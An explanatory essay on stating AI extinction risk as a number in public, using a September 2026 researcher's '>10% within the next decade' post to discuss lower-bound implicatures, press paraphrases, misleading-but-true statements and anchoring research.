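# Stating AI risk as a number in public: lower bounds, ranges and the effect of a low anchor

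## The "more than 10%" statement of September 2026 and the terms needed to discuss it

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often state their estimate of the probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some give only a lower bound, such as "more than 10%". One such statement reached an unusually large audience on 8 September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.

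Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had announced on X that Tuesday that he had quit after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers choose phrasing that will "sound sensible" in the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

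Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also includes his qualification that present models pose a low risk. He worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. A second Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees worry more.

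Only Hubinger gave a probability. The deadlines also differ, since "the end of the decade" falls around 2030 and "the next decade" runs to September 2036.

Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million views two days after the resignation. One user can view a post several times, so the number of views can exceed the number of people reached. Both counts are for Coxon's thread, not Hubinger's reply. The reply got its own coverage, and by the next day the headline of Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) had dropped "more than" from the figure.

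Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, pointed out that former lab employees had made such claims before, and found the responses from inside the company more startling than the resignation. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was "shocked" and asked why anyone would want to say such a thing, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*. Like many others, she suspected that the statement was marketing. Others doubted that the researchers meant it. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, describes people who reasoned that anyone who believed this would be bombing data centres instead of posting online.

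AI researchers had been putting numbers on this risk for years. Goedecke traces the published argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity to at least 2008, and the custom of asking colleagues for their probability of it to around 2010. Surveys also asked for such figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, recalls one from 2022 in which machine learning researchers typically answered 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The mathematician Timothy Gowers remarks in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position. Hubinger's number would not have startled people in those circles.

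Most of the public had never encountered the practice of stating AI risk as a number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* likens how they heard the figure to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe. The article suggests that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the labs took the figure as a safety alarm.

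### Credences and frequencies

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 100%. Suppose a woman has lent her brother £500, and a friend asks whether he will pay it back by Christmas. She thinks about his new job, his other debts and what happened last time, and answers "about 70%". The figure expresses how strongly she expects to be repaid, and isn't calculated from a table of repayments. It also commits her to regarding 70p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if he repays by Christmas and nothing otherwise. If she would refuse to pay even 40p, and has no particular dislike of gambling, her credence is lower than the 70% she stated.

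A frequency comes from counting. If it rained on 30 of the last 100 days that began with a certain pattern of pressure and cloud, the frequency of rain after that pattern is 30%, and anyone who checks the same records will get the same answer. But two people can know all the same facts about the brother and still disagree about him, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

Shendruk (2026) drew this contrast in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a week after Hubinger's post. She argued that tomorrow's chance of rain is based on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on more than a hundred years of aviation data, but AI has never caused an extinction. She called the 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". Two days before her article, the software engineer Jake Gold had made a related complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026).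 He argued that non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting such an event.

People who take the risk seriously largely concede that estimates of it rest on little evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) observes that there is, fortunately, little empirical evidence, so experts fall back on best guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and, in the same interview, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist Tim Harford quotes him in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

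The figure therefore lacks the authority of a measurement, but it still conveys information. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends probabilities for one-off events because they let people say what they expect with more nuance and reason where there is no obvious set of similar past cases. Forecasters who give them also have to put their reputations at stake. The lender's answer shows the first advantage: "he'll probably pay" would cover anything from 55% to 95%.

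The appeal to reputation is weaker when the subject is extinction. Forecasters ordinarily earn trust through repeated predictions. If roughly seven in ten of the things a person rates at 70% come true, that person's credences deserve some weight. Harford describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague experts, which was to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If humanity is still here in September 2036, that will count heavily against anyone who had said 90%, because they gave survival only a 10% chance. It will barely distinguish a forecaster who said 15% from one who said 1%, because they gave survival chances of 85% and 99%. Harford mentions a partial solution, a new project involving Tetlock that also forecasts smaller AI disasters. People can observe these and may learn something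 from them about larger ones.

For now, people can do little to check a figure like Hubinger's against reality. But the figure is also a report of what the speaker believes, which can be faithful or misleading whatever AI goes on to do. A listener who thinks Hubinger is badly wrong about AI may still want to know what he believes.

### One belief in three forms

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence, or probability, that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people mean literal extinction, as Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Only some speakers set a date.

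Speakers may also leave a condition unstated. For example, someone might think there is a 50% chance that a company builds superintelligence this century, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if one does. With the same beliefs, that person could answer "40%", assuming superintelligence is built, or "20%" (50% of 40%), the overall chance if other routes to catastrophe are ignored.

By these standards Hubinger's post was fairly definite. He named the outcome, the death of all humans, and the period, ten years. Shendruk quotes his words correctly but then restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030, combining Hubinger's figure with the date in Coxon's thread. The restated claim is considerably more frightening because it applies the same percentage to four years instead of ten.

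Suppose a researcher has thought about AI risk for years. Pressed for one figure, she would say 20%, but she could defend 10% on a hopeful reading of the evidence and 50% on a gloomy one, and she would be surprised if anyone persuaded her to go outside that range. She could give the public her estimate in any of the following forms.

- "I think the chance is about 20%." This is a point estimate, a single figure given as the best guess.
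- "I think the chance is more than 10%." This is a lower bound, a statement that the probability exceeds some figure.
- "I think the chance is between 10% and 50%." This is a range, a statement with a lower and an upper figure.

Each sentence is true to her belief, but a listener learns different things from them. The point estimate tells him where she comes down and nothing about how easily she might move. The range shows how unsettled she is, though he cannot tell from it that she leans towards the lower end. From the lower bound he learns neither her best guess nor her upper limit. Someone whose best guess was 11% could say the same words with equal truth, and so could someone at 90%. (It is not obvious what a range means when one person gives it, because a single credence already expresses uncertainty. For now, take its limits to be the figures she thinks she could defend.)

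Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower bound. His post does not reveal whether his best guess was 12% or 60%, or whether he had one.

The difference between 10% and the imaginary researcher's 20% matters because of the number of lives involved. Gowers points out that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.1% of everyone alive. By the same arithmetic, going from 10% to 20% adds more than 800 million expected deaths. One could argue that the difference has no practical effect, since hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, so 10% already justifies whatever 20% would. That argument has some force, but it assumes a listener who takes 10% as a floor and finds it intolerable. Another listener may remember 10% as what the experts think, half the researcher's actual estimate, and weigh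 the remaining 90% chance of things turning out fine against what would be lost by slowing AI down.

When a speaker's estimate spans a wide range, or is well above the lower bound she states, what does the listener end up believing, and is she responsible for it? A builder who tells a customer that a roof will cost "more than £1,000" while privately expecting £5,000 has said nothing false, but few customers would accept that defence when the bill arrived. The researcher's case is less clear, because the builder has priced hundreds of roofs and could easily have given his real figure, whereas she may have stated a lower bound because it was the only part of her belief she felt sure of.

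## What "more than 10%" says and what listeners take from it

Taken literally, "more than 10%" includes every probability above 10%, even certainty. But few listeners would guess that the speaker was certain, because people also consider what she could have said instead.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained such guesses with rules that people in a cooperative conversation expect one another to follow. One of them, the maxim of quantity, is that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs. If a manager asks how many job applicants were good and his colleague answers "some of them", he will assume that some weren't. She hasn't said so, but if they had all been good she could just as easily have said "all". Linguists call this an implicature, meaning something listeners infer from a speaker's choice of words beyond their literal meaning.

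Listeners apply the same reasoning to lower bounds. A speaker who put the chance of catastrophe at 60% could say "more than 50%", which is just as short as "more than 10%" and far more informative. A listener who hears "more than 10%" therefore concludes that the speaker's estimate is probably only a little above 10%. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, applies the maxim to a climate scientist who predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees". He argues that listeners should expect something like 1.7 degrees, because a scientist with a much larger rise in mind would have named a higher bound.

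This reasoning works only if the speaker has a more precise view and is willing to share it. If she can vouch only for "more than 10%", a listener who takes her estimate to be 12% wrongly assumes she has an upper limit in mind.

### Experiments on "more than"

Linguists long thought that "more than" didn't suggest an upper limit. "John has more than three children" doesn't suggest that he has exactly four, even though the speaker could have said "more than four". *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions* (Cummins, Sauerland and Solt, 2012) gives the counterexample "John's birthplace has more than 1000 inhabitants". The sentence is true if John was born in London, but listeners will picture a much smaller place.

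They explained the difference by how finely people divide the number scale. A speaker who says "more than 1,000" is choosing among round numbers. She never considered saying "more than 1,001", so listeners learn nothing from her not saying it. But "more than 2,000" and "more than a million" were just as easy to say, and listeners notice that she didn't say them.

To test this, Cummins and colleagues recruited 1,200 people online, in twelve groups of 100. Participants read a newspaper's report that, for example, "more than 100" people had attended a public meeting about a new highway, and estimated the attendance. Some gave a single number and others a range. For "more than 100", the median single guess was 110, the median upper limit was 149, and the most common upper limit was 150. Only five people went as high as 1,000. For "more than 110", the median upper limit was lower, at 127.5, even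 though the bound was higher. In a comment explaining their answer, one participant gave the Gricean argument: "if there was more than 150, the newspaper would say more than 150".

Hesse and Benz (2020) later disputed part of this in *Scalar bounds and expected values of comparatively modified numerals*. They put similar questions to 1,270 American English speakers and found that the number's roundness mattered little and its size mattered more. According to the summary in *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals* (Carcassi and Szymanik, 2022), the median guess was about 10 above the bound for numbers up to 200, about 100 above it in the thousands and about 1,000 above it in the tens of thousands. The two teams disagree about what determines how far above the bound people guess, but in both sets of experiments people typically guessed close to it.

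If the pattern carried over to ">10%", most people would hear a figure between 11% and 20%. This is an extrapolation, because the experimenters asked about quantities somebody could have counted, such as attendance and petition signatures, and listeners may well treat a researcher's credence about extinction differently. A newspaper that writes "more than 100" presumably has a fair idea of the total, but listeners may take "more than 10%" as an admission that the researcher has no exact figure. They would then have less reason to assume that the researcher's estimate is just above 10%.

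It also matters whether the number was already under discussion. In another experiment by Cummins and colleagues, 400 people read an exchange in which a customer tells a salesperson how many CDs he owns. Half of them saw the answer "more than 60". When the salesperson had just mentioned that the storage unit holds 60 CDs, readers' median best guess was 80 and their median upper limit was 100. When the salesperson hadn't mentioned a number, the medians fell to 70 and 80. In the first version the customer had an obvious reason to say 60, so his choice revealed less about his collection. (An earlier test with 45 participants found the same tendency for "more than", but too weakly to rule out chance.)

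10% is a familiar threshold among AI researchers, and surveys report the share of respondents who answer 10% or more. A colleague could take Hubinger's ">10%" to mean that his estimate is above that threshold, without inferring much about how far above. But Coxon's thread, which he was answering, gave no percentage, and most of the public had never heard of the threshold, so they had more reason to think he chose 10 because it was near his estimate. Even so, readers may imagine a context of their own. Cummins (2014), in *Numerical expressions, implicatures and imagined prior context*, argues that people who see a fragment of conversation infer what came before it and interpret the numbers accordingly.

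A lower bound affects how listeners explain a forecast as well as what number they guess. *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance* (Hohle and Teigen, 2018) reports three experiments with climate-related forecasts, the closest match to a statement about AI risk. In a test that Teigen describes, participants had to suggest why a glacier had an "over 30% chance" of shrinking to half its present size, and they mostly gave reasons why it would melt. Those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down. A forecaster who believed the chance was 40% could have used either phrase. People could also take an "over" forecast as a sign that the probability was rising.

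A listener can therefore come away from "more than 10%" thinking hard about how AI might kill everyone, and still underestimate how likely the speaker thinks it is. It is less clear how much the listener should read into the choice of "more than", because some speakers use it simply as the usual way to be approximate. Halberg and Teigen (2009) found in *Framing of imprecise quantities* that people use lower bounds more often than upper ones and consider them more appropriate in a wide range of contexts.

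### Three possible speakers

How much the implicature shifts a listener's estimate depends on which speakers he thinks would use the phrase. Suppose he knows that a speaker puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, 40% or 80%, and he considers the three equally likely before she says "more than 10%".

If he takes her literally, he learns nothing about which of the three beliefs she holds, since her statement is true of all of them. His expectation is still their average, (15 + 40 + 80) ÷ 3 = 45%.

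Now suppose that he also considers how people talk. He thinks that 80 in 100 speakers who believed 15% would choose this phrase, but only 15 in 100 of those who believed 40% and 5 in 100 of those who believed 80%, because the others would name a higher bound. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she holds a given belief is now proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the chance that someone with that belief would use the phrase. The beliefs started out equally likely, so only the second factor matters. The chances that the phrase came from each kind of speaker are then 80%, 15% and 5%, and his new expectation is

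(0.80 × 15) + (0.15 × 40) + (0.05 × 80) = 12 + 6 + 4 = 22%.

The same phrase has led one listener to estimate the speaker's belief at 45% and the other at 22%. If she actually believes 15%, the second listener's estimate is seven points too high. If she believes 80%, it is 58 points too low. The phrase conveys the views of moderate speakers fairly well but badly understates those of the most worried.

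Carcassi and Szymanik build this kind of reasoning into a formal model. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who discards only what a statement rules out. A speaker then chooses words that would be useful to that listener, taking into account that some expressions take more effort than others. The real listener infers from those words what the speaker probably believes. In the model, this inference also depends heavily on what the listener thought beforehand. Someone who had considered extinction far-fetched will tend to put the speaker's estimate barely above 10%, while someone who already expected researchers to be very worried may put it much higher.

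The chances of 80%, 15% and 5% are invented, and a listener could reasonably choose others. Coxon alleged that many senior people in AI pick phrasing that sounds sensible in the press. A listener who believes him should think it more likely that a very worried speaker would settle for "more than 10%". Changing the chances to 50%, 30% and 20% would raise the listener's expectation to 35.5%. But to make that change, the listener has to know something about how AI researchers talk in public, and most people who saw the figure in the news had no reason to know this.

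### How the figure changed in the press

Many people saw Hubinger's estimate only after a journalist had reworded it. Several outlets kept its meaning. Fox Business put "over 10%" in its headline, and Fortune wrote "greater than 10 percent". Maxwell dropped "more than" from both her headline and her opening sentence, though the exact ">10%" appears further down in her article. Her opening sentence also said that the danger arises "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger's post did not contain. That condition turns his overall estimate into an estimate for the case where safeguards fail or nobody builds them, which would normally imply a lower overall risk.

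Some writers quoted the bound correctly and then treated it as a value. Shendruk quotes Hubinger in full, then says in the next paragraph that he puts "a one in ten chance" on extinction. The technology site Tom's Hardware kept "More than 10%" in its headline, above the joke "Just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds". That comparison needs a definite number, but "more than 10%" sets no upper limit.

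| Where | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | ">10%" | "within the next decade" |
| Fox Business, headline | "over 10%" | "within next decade" |
| Fortune, article | "greater than 10 percent" | "within the next decade" |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | "More than 10%" | "in the next 10 years" |
| Maxwell, headline | "10%" | "Within 10 Years" |
| Shendruk, article | "one in ten", later "greater than 10%" | "by 2030" |
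| Scribner, opening sentence | "non-zero" | "in the next decade" |
| Axios, opening sentence | no figure ("could destroy humans") | "this decade" |

Journalists both weakened and strengthened the claim, though a few examples can't show how often they did each. Scribner, writing for Axios, reduced it to a "non-zero chance", which someone who put the risk at one in a billion could accept. Another Axios article that day described three Anthropic researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was Coxon's deadline, but Hubinger had allowed several more years. A third Axios article reported Hubinger's claim as he had written it, "over 10%" within the next decade.

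A paraphrase could also change whose estimate it was. Hubinger had used "we" for the belief that AI could kill all humans, but introduced the probability with "I personally think". In a broadcast carried by the public television station TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar kept "more than 10 percent" and the ten-year period, but paraphrased the message as what "we think".

When a journalist shortens Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10% chance", readers have no reason to wonder how much higher his estimate might be. The omission may seem harmless to a journalist who has already inferred that his estimate is about 11%, but it misleads readers more if his estimate is 40%.

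### The case for stating a bound

Despite these problems, a lower bound has the advantage that people who disagree strongly can all assert it. In a table of well-known estimates, Shendruk lists Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at more than 80% and the author Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 95%. Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20% and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 25%. These four would be unlikely to agree on a point estimate, but they could all sign a statement that the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. They may have different outcomes and periods in mind, and a joint statement would have to settle those. It would probably also make them look united, since Teigen reports that speakers who frame their bounds in the same direction seem to agree more than those who frame them in opposite directions.

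A bound is also harder to refute than a precise figure. If a researcher says 20%, a critic can ask why not 17% or 26%, and she will have no good answer. If she says "more than 10%", the critic has to argue that the probability is 10% or lower, and so be at least 90% confident that things will turn out fine. That is a substantial claim about an unprecedented technology, and he would need evidence for it.

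Finally, a lower bound may be enough to make a decision. Suppose a government could remove the risk entirely by pausing AI development, and it judges that the pause would do one twentieth as much harm as a catastrophe. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 5%. Knowing that it is more than 10% is enough to justify the pause, and arguing about whether the true figure is 20% or 60% would only delay the decision.

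Greg Colbourn, who writes about AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to dates. Forecasters usually give the year by which there is an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. In *AGI x-risk timelines* (2022), Colbourn argued that they should lead with the year by which the chance reaches 10%, and treat it as the deadline for being prepared. If a forecaster puts the chance of AGI at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045 but mentions only 2045, people will think they have until then to get ready, even though she thinks it could arrive by 2030. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Colbourn said that humanity would be doing much more about a 10% chance of aliens landing in the next 10 to 15 years than it was doing about AI.

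Colbourn (2026) repeated the argument in *AI Risk timelines* in January, with a much closer date. He put the chance of AGI within that year at 10% and called for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI.

Colbourn's proposal differs from Hubinger's statement in two ways. First, his 10% is the chance that AGI arrives, which must be multiplied by the probability that AGI would be catastrophic to give the chance of catastrophe. Second, it is the probability for a particular date, on a forecast that rises for later dates. A listener told "10% by 2030" can infer that the probability by 2040 is at least as high, and can ask what it is. "More than 10% within the next decade" also gives a date, but only a lower bound on the probability.

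Neither form settles whether the risk is that high. *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, a reply to Colbourn, rejects the lower bound in its title and also denies that the chance of doom given AGI is above 10%. If both probabilities are at most 10%, the chance that AGI arrives this year and causes catastrophe is at most 1%.

The argument from decisions has a weakness too, because people disagree about how much harm acting would do. Suppose a minister expects great benefits from AI and thinks a pause would do a fifth as much harm as a catastrophe. For her, the pause is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20%. She hears "more than 10%", infers about 12% and decides against it. If the researcher's actual estimate was 40% and the minister trusted it, hearing it would have changed her decision. A lower bound is enough only for listeners whose threshold is at or below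 it, and a speaker addressing millions of people can't know all their thresholds.

Even people who favour leading with a low figure can mistake a bound for a best guess. Colbourn supported his claim of a growing consensus by citing Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, who had put the chance of advanced AI within 14 years at more than 10%. When a commenter objected that this wasn't evidence for 10% within ten years, Colbourn replied in the discussion under *AGI x-risk timelines* that to him it translated to "something like 6 or 7% in 10 years". Ten fourteenths of 10% is about 7%, so the conversion would make sense if Karnofsky's estimate were exactly 10%, but he had said it was higher.

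### True statements that mislead

Philosophers distinguish lying from misleading. Roughly, a liar says something she believes to be false, while someone who misleads can leave another person with a false belief by saying only true things. Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language who has written a book on the distinction, discusses a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son yesterday and knows that he has since died. He truthfully answers that he saw the son yesterday and that the son was happy and healthy.

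Many people feel that this is better than telling her outright that her son is fine. Saul argues that, in general, it isn't. If the doctor means her to believe that her son is alive, he is trying to deceive her either way, and the truth of the sentence doesn't make the deception more acceptable. (It might still be kind, but then the lie would be kind too.)

A researcher who believes the risk is 80% and says "more than 10%" isn't lying, but she may be misleading people. That depends partly on how far her actual view is from what listeners think it is. The researcher from earlier, whose best guess was 20%, has done little wrong if listeners conclude that she believes 15%. For the researcher who believes 80%, the gap is very large, and anyone who knows how people ordinarily use "more than" can predict it.

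Her reason for choosing the bound also matters. If she has no settled estimate above 10%, "more than 10%" reports her view fairly. A listener who infers 12% is still wrong about her, but she isn't hiding a better answer. If she has a higher estimate and uses the bound because her colleagues can agree on it, without considering how outsiders would hear it, she is being careless. Or she may choose it because 80% would make her sound like a crank, hoping people will think she believes about 10%. Coxon's allegation amounts to this if the people he described have definite estimates that they keep to themselves. By Saul's reasoning, misleading people this way is hardly better than saying "about 10%". Hubinger's post alone doesn't show which of these descriptions, if any, fits him.

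A reader who sees "more than 10%" in a headline and infers a figure not far above 10% isn't being careless. He is using the same rule that lets him understand "some of the applicants were good" to mean that not all of them were, and he would misunderstand people constantly if he gave it up. One could argue that listeners are responsible for their own inferences, since the phrase is literally consistent with any figure above 10%. This has some force in conversation, where a friend can ask "How much more?" and get an answer, but someone reading a headline can't question the speaker.

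The speaker can also prevent the mistake easily, since an implicature disappears when she contradicts it. "More than 10%, and I think it could easily be 50%" adds only a few words and no longer suggests that her estimate is just above 10%. If she has a higher figure in mind, it is hard to see an honest reason to leave out the second half. A journalist might still cut it, but then the journalist would be misleading people.

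## How a first number pulls later estimates

Someone who reads "more than 10%" in a headline learns something about what the speaker believes. The number may also shift the reader's own estimate of the danger, even if the reader doubts that the speaker knows anything. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. A number someone has already seen, called the anchor, pulls their later numerical estimates toward it.

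In the most famous demonstration, the first number carried no information about the answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and participants then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

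The anchoring index expresses how strong the pull is. It is the difference between two groups' answers divided by the difference between their anchors, which in this case is

(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.36.

Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed the anchoring index in 1995, in a study of 156 Berkeley students that *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises. An index of 0 would mean that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 that the answers moved as far apart as the anchors were. First, 53 of the students estimated 15 quantities without an anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman used those answers to set a low and a high anchor on each quantity for the other 103 students. About one in seven of the unanchored students had guessed below the low anchor, and about one in seven above the high one. The anchors were therefore figures that some people believed anyway, just as some people already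 put AI risk at 10%.

### Why the number has an effect

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust their answer and stop too soon. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) illustrate this in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* with a question about the length of the Mississippi. A person asked whether the river is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles might decide that it is longer, try a somewhat higher figure and consider whether that seems reasonable. If it doesn't, they move further from the anchor. Most people find a wide range of lengths reasonable, so they tend to stop at the end of that range nearest the anchor. On this account, someone who would accept any figure between 15% and 60% for the risk from AI would end up near 15% if they started from 10%, and near 60% if they started from 90%.

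For decades, experimenters found that rewarding people for accuracy made little or no difference, though it should keep them adjusting for longer if they stop early from lack of effort. Many researchers came to prefer an explanation called selective accessibility, which Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997. Considering whether the Mississippi is 1,200 miles long brings to mind facts that fit a river of about that length, and people then rely on those facts because they have just thought of them. In the same way, a person who considers whether the risk from AI is 10% might think of reasons why disaster is possible but unlikely, while a person who considers 90% might think of reasons why it would be hard to avoid.

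Simmons and colleagues defended the older theory, arguing that rewards for accuracy often fail because people don't know which way to adjust. Suppose someone is given 500,000 as an anchor for the number of hairs on a buffalo and guesses 520,000. If the experimenter then offers him money for accuracy, he has as much reason to think he went too far as to think he stopped too soon. In their experiments, people with a stronger motive to be accurate did move further from the anchor when they were sure of the direction. A listener who hears "more than 10%" knows to adjust upward, so their theory gives some reason to hope that one who cares about the answer will go well past 10%.

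Later experiments weaken that hope. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) had 180 people estimate the lengths of rivers, telling them whether each river was longer or shorter than a given figure, the anchor. The anchor was about half the true length for some rivers and twice the true length for others. The two sets of rivers were about equally long, but participants' estimates were on average 1,567 km longer for the rivers with high anchors. The anchors had a very large effect even though participants had been told which way to adjust.

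The same experiment tested whether people stop adjusting too soon by giving half the participants only about two minutes. If people do stop too soon, the hurried participants should have stayed closer to the anchors, but they were not significantly closer. However, they reported barely more time pressure than the others, which weakens the test. Three further studies also found no effect of time. Röseler and colleagues concluded that researchers should discard the current version of the adjustment theory, and wrote that others had already falsified selective accessibility.

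People may also take the number as a hint. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* points out that participants would normally assume an experimenter had a good reason for mentioning a number, which is why researchers generally tell them it is random. This can't be the whole explanation, since Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the wheel spin. But it could strengthen the pull of a figure given by someone who leads alignment science at Anthropic.

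More than one of these processes could operate at once, and psychologists agree much more that anchoring exists than on what causes it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a set of preregistered experiments with 1,968 people, found a pattern that fit adjustment, or random noise in people's judgements, better than selective accessibility. It also found that telling people which direction to adjust had little or no effect.

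### How strong the pull is, and on whom

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 measured effects. The average was 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect remained large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means the typical person in a high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than about 80% of a low-anchor group. Anchors seem to have less influence on what people will pay. *Anchoring in economics*, which covers 53 studies of buying and selling prices, reports a moderate effect, smaller than early experiments suggested.

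The pull was weaker or absent when the number was random, when people just happened to see it, or when it measured a different kind of thing from the answer. Hubinger's figure is an estimate of the same quantity the listener is thinking about, and it comes from someone who works on the problem. Experiments with informative anchors suggest that this makes the pull stronger. In *Fooling with facts* (2019), an online experiment with 13,000 predictions, the hints were usually past values of the quantity, and the mean anchoring index was 0.61. Other researchers have found that people give more weight to an anchor from a source who knows the subject.

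The experiments may exaggerate how strongly anchors affect people in everyday life, because participants usually have to say whether the true value is above or below the anchor before they estimate it. This makes them think about the number, while someone scrolling past a headline may not give it that much attention.

In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a subject showed less anchoring. Warning people about anchoring is a less dependable protection. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* describes an experiment in which researchers explained anchoring to participants and asked them to resist it, but still found it in 14 of 18 questions. Attempts to counter the bias did reduce it in the metastudy, so a warning may help somewhat without eliminating anchoring.

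Moving towards an expert's figure can be reasonable. Someone who has never thought about AI risk and raises their estimate from 2% to 5% after hearing a specialist put it above 10% may be learning something. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has on estimates about the UN is an error.

### The survey in which 2% became 1 in 30 million

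Whether a figure of 10% pulls people's estimates up or down depends on what they believed beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has shown how difficult that is to find out. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament about threats to humanity that the institute ran in 2022. The institute also put similar questions to the public, recruiting 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

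Participants first answered in percent. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's specialists and those of its superforecasters, who had strong records of accurate prediction. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalls in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he wondered at first whether the researchers had learned anything by asking the specialists.

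The institute then asked the same pool of people a different question. It first showed them ten events with their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the chance of each catastrophe by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

| By 2100 | Median answer in percent | Median answer as "1 in X", beside the examples |
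|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the one for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000. People who had apparently agreed with the specialists now considered extinction from AI less likely than a given baby becoming president.

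An obvious explanation is that the examples acted as anchors. Seeing 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million could pull an answer down, as a low spin of the wheel did. Karger raises this objection himself and describes a follow-up in which the institute removed the least likely examples. Several people then chose the lowest odds that remained.

These people seem to have wanted to say "about as unlikely as anything can be" and used the bottom of the list to say it, which doesn't look much like adjusting from an anchor and stopping too soon. In percent, someone with the same attitude might write 1% or 2%, because those are the smallest whole numbers available and few people think to write 0.000003%. On this interpretation, the change was largely an effect of the response scale, with people expressing a vague belief in whatever numbers seemed natural in the format of the question. Karger gives the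 example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she was an optimist, and then put it at about 15%.

The "1 in X" form may also have confused some people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 can take the larger number for the larger risk. A respondent who made the same mistake might enter a huge X because he was very worried. The examples should have made this less common by showing that unlikely events have large denominators.

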